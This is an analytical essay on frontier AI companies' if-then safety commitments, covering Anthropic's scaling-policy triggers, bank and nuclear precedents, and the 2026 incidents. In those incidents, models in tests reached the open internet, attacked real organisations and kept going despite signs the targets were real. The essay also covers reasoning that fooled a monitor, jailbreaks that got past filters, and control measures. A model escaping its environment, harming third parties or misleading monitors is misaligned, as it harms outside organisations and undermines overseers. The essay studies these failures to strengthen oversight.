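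If the company crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR thought plausible, the determination came almost four months later, which is about one doubling of task length at the rate of one every 3.6 months. Most of the researchers doubted that it had crossed by then, and if they were right, the delay was shorter. If METR was also right that catastrophic risk was still low, the trigger fired before the danger, though the delay probably used up some of the lead time that a trigger is supposed to provide.

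The reliance on expected models is the clearest forward-looking element of the episode. A company that waited for observed results would still be waiting. But relying on expected models requires accurate forecasts, and well-informed people had been forecasting too small a speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A company with equally cautious forecasts would have concluded in good faith that it was nowhere near the threshold.

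Outsiders also cannot check the forecasts. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and METR could not share the forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason for them was that confidential details might help other developers go faster. That reason has some force here, because a full account of how to double the pace of AI research would spread the danger that the trigger concerns.

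Critics were not satisfied with it. Brinsa argues that when a model is already helping to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for allowing the study but wanted fewer redactions, and endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. He also observed that someone looking only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady rate of progress. The unreleased models made that argument untenable, and the public had not known how good they were.

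### What followed from the determination

The "then" part of this trigger has two columns. The first lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals' actions. Besides the "moonshot" security projects, it promises to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also promises to examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It will report on its progress and submit the reports to outside review.

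The second column lists what Anthropic recommends for every frontier developer. At this threshold, the "strong argument" against catastrophic harm has to cover anyone who might use or steal the model, even with the backing of a leading state. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. That level is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. The developer should also be able to stop its own insiders, including the chief executive, from misusing its models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to any of this alone.

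The only remaining promise to delay is in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that reaches this trigger and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every such rival has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Because several companies are close together at the frontier, neither condition is likely to apply soon.

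The way Anthropic met the threshold also leaves a gap in the review requirement. Outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report is compulsory only once a model has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic based its determination on models that did not yet exist, and its newest released model had not crossed. A literal reader could conclude that the threshold had been met but that the strictest review requirement did not yet apply. This may make little practical difference, because Anthropic had already given METR access. But it suggests that whoever added "expect" to the trigger did not adjust all the requirements that depend on it. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further.

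A trigger for this capability is also odd because faster AI research is a commercial aim, whereas nobody at an AI company wants its models to help with pathogens. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as saying that self-improving AI research is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, the trigger fires when the plan is working, and the safeguards have to be ready by a date that the rest of the company is trying, for good commercial reasons, to bring forward.

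### Banks and the trouble with lagging triggers

American bank regulators have worked with compulsory triggers for over thirty years. In the 1980s they let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks into five categories by the ratio of their capital (roughly, what a bank would have left after paying its debts) to their assets. A bank that falls into the third category has to limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and the requirements are harsher in the lower categories. When tangible capital falls to 2% of assets, regulators generally have to close the bank or take it over within 90 days.

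The law requires an official outside the bank to act and leaves that official limited room to refuse, which addresses the problem that most troubles critics of AI companies' promises. It also sets out a series of steps, so a small shortfall leads to a modest response well before the final one. Anthropic has remarked that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible, which points towards the same design.

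The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the 2008 financial crisis. Failed banks that had gone through the process cost the fund about as much, relative to their assets, as failed banks that had not. Regulators told the auditors, however, that the process helped them to close banks in an orderly way and encouraged other banks to raise capital.

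Much of the trouble was that capital is a lagging indicator. When a bank makes risky loans, its capital falls only after borrowers stop paying and the bank records the losses. Supervisors had often identified the problems well before capital ratios moved. The auditors found that measures such as earnings, loan quality and heavy concentration in one kind of lending gave earlier warning, and recommended that regulators consider adding triggers besides capital. The weakness remained after the crisis, and Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when its depositors fled in March 2023.

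A compulsory response therefore does not make up for a trigger that fires too late. Anthropic's use of "expect" allows it to act before harm occurs, whereas a capital ratio cannot trigger action until losses are recorded. But the auditors could compare hundreds of failed banks to learn which measures had given warning, and deposit insurance covered most of the harm while they learned. AI developers have no such record to help them choose indicators, and may not be able to repair the damage if they choose badly.

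### Limits on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggests tying limits to pretraining loss, which changes earlier than benchmark scores. During pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Perplexity is the same quantity in a more intuitive form. A perplexity of four means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations.

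Loss has several advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it while a model is still training, before anyone has deployed the model or worked out how to test it. It does not saturate as a benchmark does when models begin to answer every question correctly. It also tends to fall predictably as developers add data and computing power, so a company can estimate a model's final loss before training begins. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who led the 2020 research that described this pattern, replied to Pachocki on 4 December, so people at both companies are now discussing the idea.

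The regularity has become less dependable, however. METR calculated from OpenAI's published figures that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. A limit set at a fixed loss would still have worked, because it would have taken effect sooner as models reached that loss sooner, but safeguards scheduled according to the old trend would have been badly late.

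Loss is also a weak indicator of what a model can do. Two models with the same loss may differ greatly in their knowledge of pathogens, and nobody can tell from the loss how much either would help a novice. Later training that rewards a model for completing tasks can add dangerous abilities without changing the loss of the model it started from. Loss would therefore work better as an early warning than as a trigger. Reaching a certain value could oblige a company to begin building safeguards and to run the slower tests for particular dangers.

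This would fit the "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" that Anthropic's chief executive calls for among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A speed limit needs an agreed way to measure speed. Loss is a better candidate than a staff survey or a company's private forecast, but the figures are comparable only if all companies measure their loss on the same text. OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, which rivals cannot see. A limit that applied to several companies would need a body of text that none of them had trained on, and somebody outside the companies to keep it secret.

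## Whether a list of triggers can cover dangers nobody listed

A trigger can fire in time only if someone has already listed the danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have noticeably different lists, and in the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed kinds of problems that these lists covered poorly.

### What the three lists contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four triggers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that help people with basic technical training make known types, and the other covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The remaining two triggers concern automated AI research and AI systems in a position to commit sabotage.

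OpenAI has triggers for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also has "research categories", which have no triggers yet. The original five were long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision had triggers for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research, and harmful manipulation. Its approach to models that might resist human control was more exploratory.

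| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two triggers | Trigger | Trigger |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Removed in 2026 | Under research | Trigger |
| Cyberattacks | Removed in 2026 | Trigger | Trigger |
| Automated AI research | Trigger | Trigger | Trigger |
| Persuasion and manipulation | None | Moved elsewhere in 2025 | Trigger added in 2025 |
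| Sabotage or loss of control | Trigger added in 2026 | Partly under research | Exploratory |

Only two dangers have full triggers at all three companies. On persuasion, OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions. OpenAI had a trigger for persuasion in 2023, but in April 2025 it decided to rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those measures may work well, but they set no level at which the company has to hold a model back. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a trigger for manipulation.

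Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added the sabotage trigger, mainly because AI systems used inside AI companies might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. The trigger depends on how a system is used as well as on its ability. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a company could reach it by giving an existing model more responsibility.

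The same rewrite dropped nuclear, radiological and cyber risks. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic had come to think these unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and they note that cyber operations had never been a formal category, only a capability under "active assessment". Their guess fits the policy's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Most cyberattacks would fall well short of that. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands this argument but still finds it odd to leave cyber out of the core threats.

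Some of the missing dangers reappear in documents that the companies wrote for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that covers the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had removed manipulation from its main framework about a year earlier. Anthropic's compliance framework also kept the cyber and nuclear risks that its RSP no longer includes. When a company leaves a danger off its list, it often knows about the danger and has judged it too mild, too hard to measure or better handled elsewhere.

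### Who has to look for other dangers

In its first framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised a continuing process for finding "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version has a more general process, in which OpenAI uses its own research and outside advice to decide whether a capability belongs among the triggers or the research categories. The research categories are useful for tracking dangers that might later become triggers, but somebody has to notice a danger before OpenAI can add it.

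Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, and the report must cover at least the four that have triggers. Readers can dispute the explanation, but the rule doesn't require Anthropic to look for risks beyond those four, and the company could comply every time by giving the same reasons for the same four. Google DeepMind promises to keep looking for other risks but doesn't say how.

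The EU Code goes furthest. For each model it covers, a developer has to work through roughly these steps:

1. It lists risks that the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
2. It consults evidence about the model and similar ones, including past incidents.
3. It decides which of these risks are "systemic", broadly meaning that they come from the most advanced capabilities and could do harm on a large scale. The four named risks always count.
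4. It writes scenarios for each systemic risk and tests the model, partly with open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour.

The developer still makes most of the judgements, and an unimaginative developer could produce a long document containing nothing new. Open-ended tests and past incidents depend least on imagination, because either can reveal a danger that nobody at the company had pictured. The events of 2026 suggest that incidents may reveal more of these dangers than tests do.

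### The intrusions of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. A fourth, dating from January, turned up in August while staff were collecting records for METR. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

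In each of Anthropic's four cases, testers told the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They also told it that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured and the connection was open. The models attacked real systems, in some cases after seeing good evidence that the systems were real.

No trigger in Anthropic's policy covered this. The company's removal of cyber from the list does not fully explain the gap, because the January incident happened before the rewrite. A cyber trigger probably would not have applied anyway, because in the first three cases the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, that are far less demanding than the abilities such triggers describe. The sabotage trigger did not apply either. It concerns systems with access to sensitive assets, and these tests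 ran on separate infrastructure that could not reach Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data.

OpenAI had a cyber trigger, and its models exploited a previously unknown flaw, which is part of its description of the "Critical" level. Below that level, however, the framework mostly required safeguards before release, and these models were still in testing. OpenAI was monitoring the activities it considered riskiest, chiefly internal use of its frontier models and their main training runs, but it later acknowledged that this left out some training and test runs in which models used tools. So the company also had a list of dangerous activities, and the break-in came from an activity that was not on it.

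The tests that caused the trouble were the kind companies use to find out whether a model has reached a trigger. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards during these tests so it could measure what the underlying model could do, which is sensible if the environment is sealed. But testing in the frameworks is meant to warn of danger, and the companies had paid much less attention to the harm that testing itself could cause.

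Another company's disclosure led to the discovery of Anthropic's incidents. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In one case, a public software repository's automatic defences removed a malicious package within an hour, but nobody knew that an AI model had uploaded it. In another, the model stopped when it identified its target as real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the episode.

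In its fuller analysis in September, Anthropic identified two faults: the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to finish a task. It had reported milder forms of both in earlier models, but it had never tested a cyber exercise with mixed signals about whether the environment was real and no permitted way to succeed. Someone could have had "reckless behaviour" on a list of triggers for years without thinking of that combination.

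Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of them with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish a task. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, and its slightly poorer results on alignment tests were within the normal variation between runs, so the company chose that one. It now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake, and the decision probably made the model worse. In a later simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in about a third. Most triggers measure a model's capabilities, so they would not detect a change in how it tends to use them.

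### Whether general safeguards cover the gap

Karnofsky conceded in the Carnegie Endowment primer that the most important risks from AI may not be the ones getting attention, and may include some that no one has thought of. He argued that safeguards such as strong security for model weights would probably help against those too.

The intrusions give Karnofsky's reply mixed support. Security for model weights did not prevent them, because nobody stole a model. Filters against misuse, which seem much narrower, would have helped more. Anthropic built its cyber classifiers to stop people from using Claude to attack others. When it tested them on records of the first three incidents, it found that they would have blocked all three, although no human attacker was involved. The classifiers were switched off during the incidents, but the test showed that a safeguard designed for one threat could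 work against another, much as Karnofsky hoped.

Anthropic's security work also suggests that general safeguards help against unforeseen threats only where a company has thought to install them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push that began in April. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. This block guards against thieves, careless staff and runaway models. It would have kept the models off the internet if it had applied in the partner's environment, but the push had missed evaluations, particularly those run by third parties.

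Karnofsky's reply also poses a problem for if-then commitments. If a safeguard is valuable because it works against dangers nobody has foreseen, a company should not wait for a model to reach a trigger for one particular danger before adopting it, because the unforeseen danger could arrive first. Cost may justify delaying security that could withstand a leading state, but it does not justify delaying checks that a test environment is sealed or complete record-keeping, both of which a company could promise unconditionally.

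### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky explained in *Searching for Safety* (1988) why preparing for known dangers can be a poor defence against others. He distinguished anticipation (predicting and preventing particular dangers) from resilience (coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them). He thought anticipation was best suited to dangers that people could predict well and knew how to handle. When they could not predict well, they risked using resources on dangers that never came and having less left for those that did.

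Wildavsky's "anticipation" is narrower than Guston's, which does not depend on prediction and is in some ways closer to what Wildavsky called resilience. An if-then commitment is anticipation in Wildavsky's sense, because somebody has to name the danger and choose the safeguards beforehand. Even a sincere, forward-looking commitment can be the wrong tool for a danger that nobody can describe yet.

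After OpenAI's disclosure, the companies were reasonably resilient. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it began its review, found three incidents by the next day, and urged other laboratories to search their own records. It could find the incidents because it had kept its records. Its first search missed some records and therefore the January incident, so it then scanned about 481 million. This kind of resilience takes preparation, but nobody needs to know in advance what the records will be used for.

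Defenders of triggers can fairly reply to Wildavsky that people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. The most serious effect that Anthropic identified in July was access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. That was bad for the company concerned, but far less harmful than a pandemic would be. Anticipation is worth the effort for engineered pathogens, because the danger is fairly well understood and the first mistake could be intolerable. A model's odd behaviour in a new kind of test is much harder to predict, and so far people have been able to contain the damage. But nobody can be sure that they will be able to contain the damage from every unforeseen danger.

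### What nuclear operators learned from Three Mile Island

American nuclear regulators faced a version of this problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out, but the light showed only whether the valve had been sent a signal to open. Another instrument led them to think there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

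Emergency procedures at the time were organised by type of accident, so operators had to identify the accident before they could follow the instructions for it. The instructions for a loss of coolant led them to expect the pressure and water level to fall together, but that morning the pressure fell while the level appeared to rise. The accident was in a sense on the list, but the operators could not recognise it from the description.

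In 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidelines for the Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures* called for procedures organised by function. Operators would check whether the plant was still doing the few things that keep it safe, and restore any that were failing, without first having to diagnose the cause. A supplement to the commission's post-accident requirements told plants to install a display for this purpose, covering five matters:

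- control of the nuclear reaction;
- cooling of the core;
- the integrity of the cooling system;
- control of radioactivity;
- conditions in the containment building.

The industry also kept its list of accidents. In the procedures that owners of Westinghouse reactors adopted, operators still try to identify the accident, because a specific remedy is usually better when the diagnosis is right. While they do, someone regularly checks the basic functions in order of importance. If one of them is in serious trouble, restoring it takes priority over the instructions for the supposed accident. This makes a wrong diagnosis much less dangerous, because the checks don't depend on it.

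Three Mile Island also shows how important it is to share incidents. In September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the fault in time. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wanted to warn other operators, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island in the next eighteen months. By comparison, Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

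### What a trigger defined by function would look like

For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a short list of conditions that must hold whatever the model is doing, with a fixed response when one seems to be failing. The table gives some possibilities.

| Function | Sign of failure | Response before anyone knows the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Models reach only what staff have allowed | A model probes the edge of its environment or unexpectedly gets online | Block the action, end the run and alert a person |
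| Staff can stop any model | A model goes on working after an order to stop | Cut off its computing power |
| Only the developer holds the weights | A large, unexplained flow of data leaves the system | Close outside connections |
| Staff can tell what a model has done | Records are missing or contradict each other | Suspend the model's sensitive work |

The first row describes existing practice. After the intrusions, Anthropic built a classifier that detects such attempts during tests and responds as the row specifies. OpenAI adopted a rule for cases where its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the report is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. Neither response requires anyone to decide whether the model is malicious, confused or following instructions too literally.

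The companies have also made fixes for this particular accident. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, and the company asks outside testers to confirm that their tasks can be solved. These fixes are worthwhile, but they only add one more accident to the list. The new monitors cover more, since they would also respond if a model left its environment for a different reason. The safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also depend less on naming each danger, because they are arranged by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

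Triggers of this sort need instruments that measure the function itself, which the light at Three Mile Island did not. Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tried one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described everything as a simulation, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. But on another incident, the monitor caught the model only because the model had acknowledged the harm in its reasoning. A developer would probably want to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and to act on an alarm from either.

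By design, a function trigger also fires only after something has begun to go wrong. Reactor operators often have some time to restore cooling, but a company that notices its model's weights being copied out of its systems may have only minutes to respond, and it cannot get them back afterwards. Some of the worst dangers would not disturb these functions at all. If a user persuaded a model to explain how to make a pathogen, the model would still be inside its permitted environment, its weights would be secure and its records would be complete. To prevent that, a developer has to know beforehand what the model can explain.

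## Whether commitments change what a company does once they become costly

The best evidence that an if-then commitment can change a company's behaviour is the set of filters Anthropic built to keep a model from explaining how to make a pathogen. Anthropic had promised strong protection against jailbreaks before it knew whether it could provide it. The same policy contained a far more expensive promise, to pause if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic never had to keep that promise, and dropped it in February 2026.

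Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest account of both promises in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which explained the change on the day the new policy came out. He worked on the idea with METR in 2023, began advising Anthropic on its RSP about a year after the company adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He gives his own views, not the company's, and he knows what happened in meetings that no outsider attended. But he is defending a change he had been urging for a year, and he has a financial stake in the company through his marriage. Outsiders can check few of his examples, so the passages where he admits mistakes or doubts deserve the most weight.

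### What the promise got done

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons better than they would without something very like the RSP. The company's researchers prioritized the filters, called "Constitutional Classifiers", largely because the policy pressured them to.

Besides inventing the filters, the company needed engineers to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters had blocked, decide whom to exempt, and get the companies that host Claude on their own platforms to run the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and they did not all agree about what was dangerous. Because the goal was public and the company's leaders supported it, the Responsible Scaling Officer could push each department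 to meet it. Karnofsky thinks that otherwise only some teams would have cared, and the protection would have been weak because so many things have to go right at once.

Publishing the reasoning helped too. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why it thought it met the standard. Nobody is forbidden to change a filter or grant an exemption, but according to Karnofsky, when someone has proposed doing so since then, a colleague has often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

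The coordination was less complete than he believed. When he wrote, the filters had been off for nine months on contractors' conversations, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed.

How much the filters achieve is also uncertain. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented under Karnofsky's post that people could jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours' effort, which would hardly slow down a serious weapons project. An Anthropic employee replied that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which the filters were not then meant to cover. But one of the people behind that example said they had later got past the biological filters too, in about 40 hours, using a general method that Anthropic has since patched. Another commenter added that a person trying many prompts gives the company's monitors more chances to notice. Forty hours is still not much for someone planning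 mass murder, and Karnofsky says he is "pretty uncertain" whether the goal was worth the energy it received.

The results for security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security teams faster and to concentrate on a few measures, above all limits on how quickly data can leave its systems, which slow the copying of files as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. He takes some of the blame because he had stressed the theft of weights.

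Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought the standard did not cover such people, and he says Anthropic would probably meet that lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data. Anthropic chose the lower standard eight days before activating ASL-3. The promise had led to real work, but as the deadline approached the company also moved the requirement closer to the security it already had.

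### Where the promise distorted the work

In Karnofsky's account, the trouble came with the next triggers up. The old policy gave little detail about the safeguards beyond ASL-3, but people generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach these triggers within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security by then, except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

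He says the ASL-3 work lost its urgency because a target nobody could reach did not help anyone decide what to do next. He also says staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

The other effect was on risk assessment. Declaring one of these triggers met would have hurt Anthropic a great deal and, he thought, done little for anyone else. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" while helping to make these calls, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable ones.

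Anthropic's public record shows how much such pressure could have affected its judgements. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the trigger for automating entry-level research. It conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report anyway, which was close to what the trigger would have required. Declaring the trigger met would have had fairly mild consequences, but the same kind of judgement would have been much harder to make honestly if the trigger could have halted the company.

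Karnofsky also warns that people who find a rule unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. He presents this as a danger when rules are demanding and gives no example of staff doing it. The closest example is in Anthropic's review of its first year, which lists a round of tests as a breach because the company finished them three days late. The testers had used the extra days to get better at drawing out what the model could do, so a team that cared only about compliance would have run worse tests to meet the deadline.

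He concludes that a public goal drives people hardest when it is ambitious but achievable, just as he would run five kilometres faster by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. This explains the pattern well, but so does the size of the sacrifice each goal required. The filters took money and effort and annoyed some customers, whereas achieving security against states might have meant losing Anthropic's place at the frontier. The achievable goals also required smaller sacrifices, so we cannot tell from one company's history which factor made the difference. And if a company judges for itself what is achievable, it will probably be tempted to call any goal that requires a very large sacrifice impossible.

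### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic publicly promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such general promise.

Karnofsky thought Anthropic had been using the old table of triggers and safeguards for too many purposes at once. It used the table to recommend what would make AI safe worldwide, to organise its public risk assessments, and to drive its own staff. The new version uses industry-wide recommendations for the first purpose, the Risk Reports for the second, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap for the third. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but security against the hackers of leading states is now only a recommendation.

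The policy does make it embarrassing to go ahead with something dangerous. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and justifies continuing partly by pointing to other developers, it must explain how it compares with them, what good will come of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report, whereas the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's protection that is clearly better and no more expensive to adopt, but it need not delay anything in the meantime.

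The official reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses and the rest continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told an interviewer that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Karnofsky sees the rewrite mainly as a way to correct flaws in the design, though he acknowledges that his colleagues explain the change differently. He believes some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem.

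The two reasons lead to different conclusions about whether Anthropic should restore its promise to pause. If the problem is competition, Anthropic should restore it once its rivals make the same commitment or a law binds them all. If the problem is that nobody can describe in advance when a pause would be wise, Anthropic should leave the promise out even then. Karnofsky has a private document on the circumstances that might call for a unilateral pause, but he has very little confidence that he could turn it into workable conditions.

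Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently with version 3.4 in July 2026. Some changes strengthened the policy and others weakened it. In April the company stated more clearly that it might pause even where the policy did not require it, and it gave the Trust power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. In July it narrowed its promise to share the fully unredacted reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees.

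### Escape clauses at three companies

Anthropic could have left its promise to pause in place and used the escape clause when a pause was required. Williams and Freund trace how that clause broadened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's triggers without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

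OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause with more conditions. OpenAI may reduce its own requirements after confirming that a rival has developed or released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser. The company describes some of its measures as recommendations to the industry and says that whether it adopts the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

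As written, OpenAI's clause is the hardest of these to abuse, because it requires an announcement and sets a floor. But the floor is low if the rival is reckless enough, and OpenAI decided in August 2026 to rewrite the whole framework. Google DeepMind's wording would let it do less without citing a particular event.

Anthropic now has little need of an escape clause, because its default is to go ahead. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from a high level of protection and could come down if others did not match it, whereas now it starts lower and will go up if others do or if it has a clear lead. Developers know little about each other's safeguards. Previously, Anthropic needed some grounds for thinking that a rival was careless before it could relax its own. Its current promises to delay bind it only when there is clear evidence that rivals are far behind or strong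 evidence that they are careful, so it may continue whenever the evidence is poor.

METR had hoped that a company would cause alarm by using such a clause. Karnofsky now thinks this was a mistake, because there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after paying for a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that its models posed a high risk of helping novices make weapons. He thinks that if Anthropic had used the clause then, nobody would have been alarmed, and other developers would have learned that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

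That prediction is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Dropping the promise openly could teach other developers the same lesson.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Habryka's main charge is that Anthropic's staff had presented the RSP as binding. He writes that employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound them to the mast, and that he should hold the company to its thresholds. When a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

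After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had only been describing the text, and had not meant that Anthropic would never change it. Habryka thought this missed the point. He imagined assuring a LessWrong user that the site's privacy policy forbade passing on private messages, then changing the policy a week later and passing them on.

The text had always allowed for revision, and even Habryka agrees that Karnofsky himself had been consistent. The 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer gave regulation as the eventual aim and suggested an escape clause. But Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression of a firm promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, was more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the first policy's text and many staff statements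 in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. Thomas called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

After these concessions from employees, there is little dispute that outsiders had good reason to expect more than they got, and that some of them acted on that expectation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argued that Anthropic had used the impression of a firmer commitment to dismiss objections, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to hard rules. Thomas accepted that the RSP had helped somewhat with recruitment. On regulation, he replied that the RSP was meant to show that such rules worked, so that governments would adopt them, and that if they worked badly it was better to find out before they became law.

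Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, and he doesn't think it should have paused merely because it had said it would. He still holds that it "importantly broke promises" and should face consequences. These views are consistent, because a promise is informative only if breaking it has consequences for whoever made it, and for a voluntary policy those are mostly angry criticism. He and Habryka now want Anthropic to say it "intends" to do things, rather than that it is "committed" to them. In a second post on the details, Mowshowitz concludes that the company has almost no meaningful commitments left about when to release a model.

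One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out a drawback of using anger to enforce commitments. Critics were criticizing Anthropic more loudly for weakening its promises than they were criticizing OpenAI, which the reader thought took safety far less seriously. A company watching this might conclude that it is safest to promise nothing.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options:

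- It could keep the promise and really pause, and so fall behind.
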